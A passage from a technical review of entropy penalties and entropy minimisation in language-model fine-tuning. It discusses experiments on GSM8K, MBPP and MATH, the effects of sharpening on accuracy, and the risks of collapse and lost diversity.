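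The penalty should apply only to text the model will have to write. Dhanakshirur and colleagues therefore mask the prompt, leaving its tokens out of both terms of the loss. Without the mask, training would also lower the model's entropy on the wording of the user's question. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) restricts its entropy loss to generated tokens for the same reason.

Numerical precision needs more care than in ordinary SFT. The models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits, so 0.999 rounds to 1, whose contribution to the entropy is zero. The problem is worse when summing the tail. In the even-tail example, each rare token contributes about one millionth of a nat, which is too little to change a running total of 0.01 kept in bfloat16. Dhanakshirur and colleagues therefore compute the softmax in 32-bit precision. Even then, a very small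 probability can round to zero, and zero times the logarithm of zero is undefined, so it is safer to compute the log-probabilities directly from the logits.

The 32-bit numbers take up a lot of memory. For competition mathematics, Dhanakshirur and colleagues put two sequences of up to 1,024 tokens on each device at a time. A table of 32-bit values with 151,936 probabilities at each of 2,048 positions fills about 1.2 gigabytes, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, needs several such tables at once. For the seven-billion-parameter model, these tables did not fit in memory alongside the weights.

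They solved this by processing 512 positions at a time, so one table takes about 0.3 gigabytes. The program adds up each chunk's losses, discards its intermediate values, and recomputes them when calculating the gradient. This gives numerically the same result as the full calculation but requires one extra pass through the softmax.

A cheaper approximation would keep only the most likely tokens, but it would miss the tail that the penalty is supposed to remove. Li, He and colleagues minimise entropy over the 100 most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to 1, in order to adjust the strength of an update that fine-tuning has already learned. They show that the full entropy has three parts:

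$$H(p) = h(m) + m\,H(\text{head}) + (1-m)\,H(\text{tail})$$

Here $m$ is the total probability of the top tokens, and $h(m)$ is the entropy of the two-way split between head and tail. For the even tail and a head of 100 tokens, the three parts are 0.056, 0.0001 and 0.119. An entropy penalty on the head alone would be almost zero, even though 1% of the probability is in the tail.

The full sum adds little computation. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) makes this argument for a related quantity that also requires a sum over the vocabulary at every step. To produce a logit, the model's output layer multiplies a few thousand pairs of numbers and adds the products. Turning that logit into a contribution to the sum takes a few more operations, so the order of the running time doesn't change. Dhanakshirur and colleagues likewise describe the extra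 time as negligible compared with that of the rest of the network.

Their method needs no additional demonstrations, sampled outputs or verifier calls during training, but it does need a value for $\lambda$, which the theory doesn't determine. On school word problems, they tried eight nonzero penalty strengths with five training runs for each, so a developer who searches as widely needs many fine-tuning runs instead of one.

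## Experiments with the entropy penalty

Dhanakshirur and colleagues tested the penalty on school word problems (GSM8K), introductory Python exercises (MBPP) and competition mathematics (MATH). For each dataset, they fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with cross-entropy alone and with the penalty added at a range of strengths.

| | GSM8K | MBPP | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
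| Training problems | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Test problems | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Nonzero values of λ | 0.3 to 8 (eight values) | 0.3 to 6 (seven values) | 1 to 8 (four values) |
| Runs per value | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The demonstrations were the reference solutions that come with the datasets, one per problem. Training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Each run passed through the training problems three times, with 16 problems per update and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. This took about 190 updates for each mathematics dataset and fewer than 60 for MBPP. Runs with the same λ differed in how LoRA was initialised and in the order of the training data.

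### Greedy accuracy

The main results use greedy decoding. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with a dash where there was no run.

| λ | GSM8K | MBPP | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy alone) | 49.1 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| 0.3 | 50.6 | 53.8 | – |
| 0.5 | 50.8 | – | – |
| 0.7 | – | 56.6 | – |
| 1 | 52.8 | 57.1 | 45.8 |
| 1.5 | – | 55.4 | – |
| 2 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 55.0 | 53.4 | – |
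| 4 | 55.4 | – | 47.2 |
| 6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | – |
| 8 | 58.2 | – | 46.7 |

Every penalised setting has a higher average than cross-entropy alone, but the effect of λ differs by benchmark. On GSM8K, accuracy rises with every increase in λ, so it may peak above the largest value tried. On MBPP, accuracy peaks at λ = 1 and loses most of its gain by λ = 3, which Dhanakshirur and colleagues attribute to excessive sharpening. On MATH, accuracy dips at λ = 2 by fewer than four problems out of 200, so the shape of the MATH curve is uncertain.

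The GSM8K result is the most reliable. The worst of the five runs at λ = 8 scored 55.4%, above the best cross-entropy run at 50.8%. On MBPP, the worst run at λ = 1 (56.0%) also beat the best cross-entropy run (54.5%). But repeating a run with a new seed doesn't measure how much the result depends on which problems are in the test set. The gain on MBPP is about nine problems out of 200, and on MATH about ten. If two MBPP models disagreed on 15% of the problems, a 4.4-point difference between them would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. Averaging over five runs would remove only part of that error. The GSM8K gain is about 45 problems out of 500, and would be about four standard errors even if the models disagreed on a quarter of the problems.

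The paper describes no separate validation set for choosing λ, and its headline gains use the λ that scored best on the test problems, which probably inflates them somewhat. Fixing λ at 1 for all three datasets would have given gains of 3.6, 4.4 and 3.8 points, instead of 9.0, 4.4 and 5.2. Averaged over every nonzero λ in the grid, the gains are 5.1, 2.3 and 3.9 points. So the penalty can improve results without a lucky choice of λ, but the size of the gain depends on that choice. Carrying λ = 6 over from GSM8K to MBPP, for example, would have given a gain of about one point.

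### Sampled decoding

Dhanakshirur and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.8, without cutting off the tail of the distribution, to get a measure closer to verifier risk. They drew eight samples per problem on GSM8K and four on the other datasets. The gains roughly doubled, to 19.0 points on GSM8K, 10.1 on MBPP and 9.8 on MATH.

The researchers interpret the larger gains as a sign that the penalty removes probability from wrong outputs, but they acknowledge that sampling from a sharper distribution at a temperature of 0.8 resembles sampling from the original distribution at a lower temperature. Comparing the penalized model with greedy decoding of the cross-entropy model shows how much this matters, since a developer could use greedy decoding instead of training with a penalty.

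| | Cross-entropy, sampled | Cross-entropy, greedy | Best penalised, sampled | Best penalised, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 38.3% | 49.1% | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| MBPP | 42.2% | 52.7% | 52.4% | 57.1% |
| MATH | 37.0% | 42.0% | 46.8% | 47.2% |

Switching the cross-entropy model to greedy decoding recovers 57% of the penalty's gain in sampled accuracy on GSM8K, about half on MATH and all of it on MBPP. The strongest penalty on MBPP, λ = 6, raised sampled accuracy by 9.3 points but greedy accuracy by only 1.1. Most of the extra benefit under sampling there comes from drawing fewer unlikely tokens, which can be done without new training. Sampling the cross-entropy model at several lower temperatures would have measured this directly, but the paper reports only one temperature.

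A change in temperature cannot explain the gains under greedy decoding, because temperature never changes which token ranks first. The penalised models must have learned to rank different tokens first at some positions.

### Other Rényi orders

If those changes came from a smaller support, one might expect penalties that better approximate the support's actual size to work at least as well. Dhanakshirur and colleagues tested five Rényi orders on GSM8K, with 200 test problems and three runs per setting. Cross-entropy alone scored 47.2% in this smaller test.

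| Order α | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.0% | 48.8% | 44.8% |
| 0.25 | 47.3% | 51.3% | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 54.5% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| 1 (Shannon) | 55.2% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 57.3% | 57.5% |

Entropy orders from 0.5 to 2 performed about equally well, given the spread between runs. Lower orders, which come closest to counting the support, did much worse. At order 0.25 and λ = 8, accuracy collapsed to 18.8% in all three runs.

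In the runs that collapsed, tokens outside the 100 most likely contributed only 1.6% of the sum in the penalty, so numerical noise in the tail doesn't explain the collapse. At order 0.1, the gradients were also seven to ten times the clipping threshold. Clipping shrinks the contribution of cross-entropy along with that of the penalty, which may explain part of the poor result at that order.

The paper leaves the collapse at order 0.25 undiagnosed. The gradient suggests one possible contributor. For an order other than 1, a descent step on the penalty changes the logit of token $j$ in proportion to

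$$\frac{\lambda\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(p_j - q_j), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j^{\alpha}}{\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose one token has probability 0.9999 and another has 0.0001. At λ = 8, the penalty of order 0.25 pushes the rare token down at a rate of 0.24, compared with 0.007 for the Shannon order. The low-order penalty therefore stays strong when the model is already almost certain, and it could override what the model learns from the demonstrations. It is unknown whether this happened in the collapsed runs.

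The best approximations to support size gave little or no benefit, which weakens the case that the gains come from a smaller support. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it doesn't cover a fixed order.

### The untouched models

All the comparisons so far are between fine-tuned models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists scores for the original instruction-tuned models that are higher than every average Dhanakshirur and colleagues obtained.

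| | Untouched model | Cross-entropy | Best penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (1.5B) | 73.2% | 49.1% | 58.2% |
| MBPP (1.5B) | 63.2% | 52.7% | 57.1% |
| MATH (7B) | 75.5% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

In these results, training on correct solutions made the models worse, and the entropy penalty recovered about 38% of the lost performance on GSM8K, 42% on MBPP and 15% on MATH.

The published scores come from different prompts and test sets, so the comparison is rough. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) provides a closer match for GSM8K. It tested the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 test problems without worked examples in the prompt. It measured 65.2%, which it lowered to 63.7% to allow for sensitivity to the prompt. Both figures are above the best penalised average and the best single run (60.2%).

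The untouched model's lead on MBPP is only 6 points, smaller than the 8-point gap between 73.2% and 65.2%, so it may come from differences in prompts. However, *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) measured 74.3% on MBPP for the three-billion-parameter version, close to the official 72.7%, so the Qwen figures for that benchmark don't seem inflated. The 28-point lead on MATH is hard to attribute to prompts.

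*Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning can make these models worse. After SFT on the Light-R1 dataset, the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models scored lower on average than the originals, even at the best of ten epochs, but the 7-billion-parameter model improved overall.

### Resisting the demonstrations

An alternative explanation for the gains is that the penalty makes the model learn less from demonstrations that would otherwise damage it. This is consistent with the gradient, since a strong penalty protects the model's preferred token when the demonstration contains a different one. If the model's own method is better than the reference solution, or more familiar to the model, preserving it would raise greedy accuracy even if the penalty had no special effect on wrong outputs.

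Reference solutions seem to be poor training material for such models. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) fine-tuned three models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on up to 1,000 examples per task. On GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, training on the datasets' own solutions worked worse than training on solutions other language models wrote for the same problems. They attribute the difference to familiarity, since text from another language model is more like the text the fine-tuned model itself produces. For GSM8K and algebra problems from MATH, the gap between the best and worst model-written sets was under two points, so the exact style may matter little as long as a language model wrote the solution.

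Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, studied which tokens cause models to lose general abilities during SFT. They found many positions in SFT data where the model confidently predicted a different token from the demonstrated one. When they excluded tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy from the training loss, general abilities barely declined. Their full method weights each token in proportion to the model's entropy at that position, so demonstrated tokens count for little where the model is confident. On a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ordinary SFT lowered the average on three general benchmarks from 81.1% to 76.5%, while the weighted version lowered it to 80.1%. The two methods did about equally well on mathematics.

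An entropy penalty acts on the same positions, but in a different way. The parallel is imperfect, though, because Diao and colleagues mostly protected ability outside the training task. Their models' mathematics scores didn't fall under ordinary SFT, perhaps because a larger Qwen model had written the demonstrations.

Evidence about the training task itself comes from Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They replaced cross-entropy with losses that learn less from tokens the model finds unlikely. One of them simply ignores every demonstrated token whose probability is below 0.2. Another minimises $-p$ instead of $-\log p$, which multiplies the usual gradient by $p$, so a token with probability 0.01 has a hundredth of its usual influence. They averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

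| Model | Before training | Cross-entropy | Ignoring tokens below 0.2 | Minimising −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0% | 17.0% | 32.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2% | 22.7% | 38.2% | 36.5% |

Neither loss contains a term for entropy or support size, yet both beat cross-entropy by a wider margin than the entropy penalty does. Learning less from unlikely tokens can evidently be enough to improve mathematics performance substantially. These models also performed much better after fine-tuning than before, so they did more than preserve old behaviour. They were pretrained models without instruction tuning, and may have had more to gain from learning how to present an answer.

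MBPP accuracy falls after λ = 1, which fits the rival explanation badly. If a stronger penalty only kept the model closer to its original state, accuracy should keep rising with λ towards the untouched model's score. But the penalty also changes the model, because it keeps sharpening the distribution even where the model and the demonstration agree. Resistance to the demonstrations may therefore explain the earlier rise in accuracy, while some other effect of sharpening may explain the fall.

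### The answer-only control

Dhanakshirur and colleagues ran one experiment to test their explanation that the penalty works by taking probability away from wrong outputs when a problem has many correct ones. If they are right, the penalty should bring no real gain when only one output is correct. They removed the working from the GSM8K demonstrations and trained the model to give only the final number, keeping the model, problems, seeds and values of λ the same.

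| λ | Accuracy, answer only | Change from cross-entropy, answer only | Change from cross-entropy, with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2% | – | – |
| 1 | 12.4% | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| 2 | 12.9% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| 4 | 11.5% | +0.3 | +6.2 |
| 6 | 7.3% | −3.9 | +8.4 |
| 8 | 5.6% | −5.6 | +9.0 |

The largest gain was 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 2.9. That interval isn't corrected for the experiment's eight comparisons, and the paper doesn't claim that the gain is a real effect. Strong penalties were clearly harmful, and λ = 8 halved the accuracy.

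The penalty produced no gain, as they predicted. They reason that with a single correct output, cross-entropy already puts all the probability on that output. This holds for training problems the model has fully learned, but not necessarily for new ones. A model that is right 11% of the time on new problems puts plenty of probability on wrong numbers, and the penalty could in principle have removed some of it.

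Taking out the working also lowers the model's starting accuracy. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 79.9% on GSM8K when it reasoned step by step and 22.6% when it answered directly. A model with a fifth as many parameters probably scores even lower when it answers directly. If the penalty helps by protecting what the model already does well, the gain should also vanish here because there was little to protect. The control therefore can't separate the two explanations.

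The harm at high λ is somewhat more informative. With only one correct output, the penalty should have made little difference if it had nothing left to correct. If it instead reinforces the model's first guess, it should do damage when that guess is usually wrong. Li, Qiu and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared cross-entropy with a loss that favours the model's existing predictions. On puzzles that use letters drawn with text characters, the model initially gave the demonstrated tokens an average probability of about 0.01, and cross-entropy did better. On medical questions, where the average was about 0.5, the two losses were nearly level. In mathematics, where it was around 0.8, the other loss was clearly better. This favours the rival explanation, but only modestly, since a strong entropy penalty can also select a confidently wrong policy in the theoretical examples.

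### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The easiest missing measurement to add is the accuracy of the models before fine-tuning, using the same prompts, test problems and scoring program. Comparing the wording and length of solutions would also help. If penalised models write more like the original model than cross-entropy models do, they have probably kept more of its method.

A better test would change the demonstrations without changing the number of correct outputs. Before fine-tuning, the model could write several solutions to each training problem, and the experimenter would keep one that the verifier accepts. Each problem would still have many correct solutions and only one demonstration, but the original model would assign low probability to few of the demonstrated tokens. The reverse test would use an unfamiliar task that has many correct outputs and that the model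 initially does poorly.

| Experiment | Result if the penalty removes wrong outputs | Result if the penalty resists the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only demonstrations | No gain | No gain, or harm |
| Demonstrations from the untouched model | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears |
| Unfamiliar task with many correct outputs | Gain | No gain, or harm |
| Cross-entropy with a weaker update | Less gain than from the penalty | Similar gain |

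*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a synthetic arithmetic task. Ordinary SFT raised arithmetic accuracy from 18.4% to 100% but lowered MBPP accuracy from 74.3% to 2.6%. Training on the model's own generated data left MBPP accuracy at 75.4% but raised arithmetic accuracy only to 25.0%.

For the last row, the usual tool would be a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving its distribution away from the original one, but it may be too blunt here. In the same comparison, a KL penalty left MBPP at only 18.5%. Diao and colleagues found that a KL penalty cut the mathematics average of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 66.5% to 53.6% without protecting its general abilities any better than ordinary SFT. LoRA offers a simpler control because it stores the learned correction separately, so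 an experimenter can multiply that correction by a number between 0 and 1 after training and test the result. If a scaled-down cross-entropy model matched the best penalised one, weakening the update would be enough to explain the gain.

As of December 2026, no independent replication or critique of these experiments appears to have been published. A replication could also include runs with the penalty but without the cross-entropy term, to find out how much of the gain under greedy decoding depends on learning from the demonstrations.

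## When concentrating probability raises or lowers accuracy

An entropy penalty without cross-entropy only moves probability towards outputs to which the model already assigns high probability. It contains no information about which outputs are correct, so its effect on accuracy depends on how the model distributed probability beforehand.

### The sharpening condition

One way to sharpen a distribution over complete outputs is to raise every probability to a power $\beta$ above 1 and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

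$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{p(y)^\beta}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\beta}$$

Write $A$ for the sum of $p^\beta$ over the correct outputs and $B$ for the sum over the wrong ones. The odds that a sample is correct are $A/B$, and their logarithm changes with $\beta$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\log\frac{A}{B} = \frac{\sum_{\text{correct}} p^\beta \log p}{A} - \frac{\sum_{\text{wrong}} p^\beta \log p}{B}$$

At $\beta = 1$, the first term is the average log-probability of the model's correct samples, and the second is the average for its wrong samples. A small increase in $\beta$ therefore raises the probability of the correct set if and only if the correct samples have the higher average.

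Two examples show how far accuracy can move in either direction at $\beta = 2$.

| Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.15 each | One at 0.40 | 60% | 36% | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| One at 0.40 | Sixty at 0.01 each | 40% | 96% | 3.13 | 0.30 |

With four correct outputs, the squared probabilities sum to 0.09 for the correct set and 0.16 for the wrong output. With one correct output, the sums are 0.16 for the correct output and 0.006 for the wrong ones. Entropy falls in both cases, so a drop in entropy doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

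Sharpening helps when the model spreads probability more thinly over wrong outputs than over correct ones. If $n$ equally likely outputs share a total probability $M$, their $p^\beta$ values add up to $M^\beta/n^{\beta-1}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. In the first example, accuracy would have risen to 69% if a single correct output had held the whole 60%. Dhanakshirur and colleagues expect their penalty to help on tasks with many correct solutions, but that also depends on the errors being spread more thinly still.

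The effect can also reverse as $\beta$ grows. Suppose five correct outputs have probability 0.1 each, one wrong output has 0.2, and thirty other wrong outputs have 0.01 each. Accuracy is 50% at $\beta = 1$, rises to 57% at $\beta = 1.5$ and drops to 38% at $\beta = 3$. Sharpening first shifts probability away from the thirty unlikely wrong outputs, which raises accuracy, and then shifts it from the correct outputs to the single most likely output, which is wrong.

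Lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token distribution, which is different from sharpening the distribution over whole outputs. In the earlier two-token example, the demonstrated first token has probability 0.3 and leads to one output, while a rival has probability 0.7 and leads to 100 equally likely outputs. Squaring and renormalising the probabilities of whole outputs raises the demonstrated output from 30% to 95%. Doing the same to the token probabilities at each step lowers it from 30% to 16%, which favours the rival, as the token-level entropy penalty does.

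Another option is to sharpen the distribution over answers instead of wordings. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) describes EMPO, a reinforcement learning method that groups sampled outputs by meaning and minimises the entropy of the distribution over groups. In the example with four correct outputs at 0.15, if all four are different derivations of the same number, their group has 60% of the probability and sharpening raises it to 69%. In the example with sixty wrong outputs, if all sixty arrive at the same wrong number, their group has 60% and sharpening over groups lowers accuracy from 40% to 31%, whereas sharpening over individual outputs would raise it to 96%.

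*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports that EMPO, which needs no answer key, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%. The paper also warns that a model could overfit to confident wrong answers, so EMPO skips questions where the entropy over answers is very high or very low.

### The assumption behind entropy minimisation

The idea of training models to make low-entropy predictions goes back to *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004), which addresses training a classifier from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The training objective combines the usual likelihood on labelled examples with an entropy penalty on the classifier's predictions for unlabelled examples.

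The penalty rests on the assumption that the classes are well separated, meaning that an input's label is rarely in real doubt. If so, a good classifier should be confident on almost every input, and the boundary between classes should run through regions with few examples. Grandvalet and Bengio present separation as an assumption that a user may or may not have reason to make, since unlabelled data are useless without some assumption about how inputs relate to labels.

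In a test on two artificial classes in 50 dimensions, an entropy penalty on unlabelled data lowered the average error rate over 75 set-ups from 14.9% to 14.1%. Training with every label known would have lowered it to 10.4%. The penalty helped most when the classes overlapped least. In another test, the true boundary cut through the middle of each cluster, so the unlabelled data were uninformative. Cross-validation on the labelled data set the penalty strength close to zero, and the classifier did about as well as one trained on the labelled data alone.

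Text generation violates the assumption when a prompt has several good outputs, because the "classes" then overlap. In the pizza problem, being unsure whether to multiply or add first is not an error. The assumption is more plausible for final answers, since a word problem usually has only one right number.

### Training without labels

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* drops the labelled part of the objective entirely. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues tested three methods:

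- EM-FT samples outputs from the model and directly lowers the token-level entropy along them.
- EM-RL uses reinforcement learning with low entropy as the only reward. One version measures entropy at each token, and the other uses the log-probability of the whole output.
- EM-INF leaves the weights alone and adjusts the logits at each step of decoding, using 5 to 15 gradient steps to lower their entropy.

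They compared the training methods with SFT and with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that they ran with an answer key. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Uses labels? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9% |
| SFT | Yes | 25.7% |
| EM-FT | No | 40.2% |
| EM-RL, token entropy | No | 42.9% |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9% |

Lowering token entropy through reinforcement learning gave about 95% of RLOO's gain without using any reference answers. But the model it started from was pretrained without instruction tuning. In the same paper, the developers' instruction-tuned version of that model averages 40.5% on these benchmarks with no further training. Much of the gain may therefore come from abilities that ordinary instruction tuning also brings out.

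Entropy minimisation barely raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's average over the five benchmarks was 19.6% before training, between 19.9% and 20.5% after entropy minimisation, and 25.6% after RLOO. On Minerva, one of the five, all three label-free variants lowered accuracy by more than three points. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacks some of the reasoning behaviours that Qwen already has, and that its confidence is therefore a poor indicator of correctness. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on predicting an individual's values from statements about that person. It scored 65.9% before training and at most 66.3% after.

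EM-INF raised the mathematics average of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 40.5% to 42.0%, but lowering the temperature until entropy reached a target raised it slightly more, to 43.3%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that entropy descent can reorder the less likely tokens, which temperature cannot. Reordering requires large enough steps, because tokens with equal logits receive equal updates, so one token's logit can't pass another's when the steps are small enough.

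EM-INF's best-known result is on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. With EM-INF, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on full problems rose from 4.6% to 10.7%, above GPT-4o's 9.2%. The test set has 65 problems, so the Qwen model went from solving 3 to solving 7, one more than GPT-4o.

### Dependence on the starting model

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues minimised entropy for only ten training steps, using outputs for a single problem. The table gives averages over six benchmarks in mathematics, logic and code, alongside results from entropy minimisation on a much larger dataset.

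| Model | Before | One problem | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2% | 51.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 42.9% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 33.1% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3% | 49.8% | 47.2% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 49.3% | 44.5% | 48.2% |

Entropy minimisation made SimpleRL-Zoo, which had already gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, worse, and it did not improve the instruction-tuned Qwen model. Agarwal and colleagues' Llama model was instruction-tuned and their Qwen model was not, so the difference between their Llama and Qwen results may partly reflect the stage of training. Dhanakshirur and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen models, the kind that label-free sharpening helps least.

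The 51.1% is also a favourable estimate. With identical settings, average scores differed by up to a factor of two between random seeds, and Gao and colleagues report peak performance at the sampling temperature that gave the highest peaks. The method also relies on some labels, because they chose the training problem by checking which problems the model solved only some of the time. Their example problem, about wind pressure on a sail, has a listed answer of 12.8 miles per hour, but the exact value is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7.

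Another possible explanation for Qwen's gains is that the Qwen2.5 models saw some of the benchmark problems during pretraining, which would make their confident answers right more often than on new problems. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* addresses this by pretraining a seven-billion-parameter model from scratch on decontaminated data, and reports substantial gains for that model too.

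Raising entropy can also improve accuracy, which is harder to reconcile with sharpening. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang discusses an experiment by other researchers in which an entropy bonus alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on a set of 500 competition problems by 27.4 points. If both raising and lowering entropy improve closely related models, some of the gain probably comes from a side effect of training, such as learning the answer format that the scoring program requires.

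### Collapse with longer training

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), by He, Zuo and colleagues, is the most systematic study of how these gains end. They first analyse a reward for agreeing with the most common answer among the model's own samples. They prove that training eventually gives this answer all the probability if it stays the most common throughout. Accuracy on each problem then ends at 100% or zero, depending on whether that answer is correct. When they trained on four problems separately, the most common answer started with 7% to 15% of the samples and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

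The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on about 17,000 competition problems. Accuracy at first matched that of training with an answer key, then fell while the model's reward for agreeing with itself kept rising. Accuracy eventually declined in nearly every setting tested. With the most stable combination of settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

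Different rewards failed in different ways:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole output led to very short answers, because every additional token lowers the product.
- Rewarding low average entropy per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and brings the average down.
- Rewarding the majority answer led to a slower decline, perhaps because it doesn't depend on individual tokens.

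Sharpening rarely corrected the model's answer to the problem it was training on. He et al. trained separately on 25 problems, rewarding high log-probability per token. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems, from right to wrong on one, and stayed as it was on the other 22. But when they trained on six problems where the highest-reward sample was usually wrong, the greedy answers to two other problems became correct. Those were the two that had improved when trained on directly, so they were favourable test cases.

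Over 600 steps of training with the majority reward, the model stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems and collapsed on 512 or more. In one run, scores on two mathematics contests improved even though the majority answer was wrong for almost all of the 32 training problems. The improvement therefore cannot have come from concentrating probability on right answers to those problems. General confidence or better formatting could have carried over to other problems, which would also fit the gains from an entropy bonus.

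Some models collapse sooner than others. With the majority reward, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. An SFT version of the Llama model improved first and collapsed later. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a fine-tuned Qwen model, remained stable throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from reinforcement learning with an answer key. These results suggest that fine-tuning on correct solutions can make a model's confidence a better guide to correctness, though they don't isolate the effect of that fine-tuning.

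### What correct demonstrations add

Sharpening can only redistribute what the model already has. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that self-improvement cannot create information the model lacks. The paper's optimality result for fine-tuning a model on its own best outputs requires sufficient coverage, meaning that the initial model must already give good outputs enough probability. If a correct output has a probability of one in a million, it will almost never appear in the model's own samples, but a demonstration adds it to the training data directly.

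When the model prefers a wrong output, adding a demonstration can also make training raise accuracy instead of lowering it. In the example with four correct outputs at 0.15 and a wrong one at 0.40, if each output has its own logit, a small step on the entropy penalty alone lowers the correct set's probability at any penalty strength. If the loss also includes cross-entropy on one of the four correct outputs, the correct set's probability rises as long as $\lambda$ is below about 1.7. Once the demonstrated output's probability exceeds $e^{-H}$, the penalty raises its logit as well. But the penalty still lowers the logits of the other three correct outputs, which lose probability even as accuracy improves.

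Demonstrations also fix the prefixes on which training measures entropy. The model therefore cannot earn a low-entropy reward by repeating itself, as it could if it trained on its own outputs. This removes one cause of collapse, but the model may still become confidently wrong on text it writes itself.

These advantages don't guarantee a better result. In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison, SFT gained less than a point, far less than entropy minimisation gained without labels. This may be because the style of the demonstrations was unfamiliar to the model.

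A model can learn from demonstrations first and be sharpened afterwards. Li, He and colleagues do this by minimising entropy to adjust the strength of a finished SFT update. They show that, for a choice between a correct and a wrong answer, lowering entropy strengthens the helpful parts of the update if the correct answer is already more likely, and weakens them if it is less likely. The method therefore depends on SFT or the original model having made the correct answer the more likely one often enough.

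On three Qwen models without instruction tuning, it averaged 37.8%, 43.6% and 36.6% in mathematics. These scores were 1.9 to 6.1 points higher than DFT's, which gives less weight to demonstrated tokens with low probability under the model. Models of this kind also gain from sharpening without any demonstrations, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to Llama or to instruction-tuned models.

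## Diversity collapse

In the example with four correct outputs, training on one of them with an entropy penalty raises accuracy but lowers the probability of the other three. If training continues until the model almost never produces those three, the result is diversity collapse, a loss of variety that removes acceptable alternatives. Removing wrong outputs also makes a model's samples more alike, but does not harm the user.

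Entropy falls in both cases. Suppose a model starts with two correct solutions at 0.4 each and a wrong one at 0.2:

| | Correct solution 1 | Correct solution 2 | Wrong solution | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| Error removed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Alternative lost | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

Losing the alternative lowers entropy more than removing the error does, and leaves the model wrong 20% of the time.

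If all the acceptable outputs are known, it is possible to calculate how much entropy a model had to lose to become more accurate. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, do this for tic-tac-toe and three variants of it. If $k$ of the $n$ legal moves are optimal and a player chooses an optimal move with probability $p$, the player's entropy in bits is at most

$$h_2(p) + p\log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k)$$

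where $h_2(p)$ is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. A player who picks at random among nine moves, three of them optimal, has an entropy of 3.17 bits. A perfect player can still have 1.58 bits by choosing evenly among the three optimal moves. If a perfect player's entropy is zero, the last 1.58 bits of the fall did nothing for accuracy.

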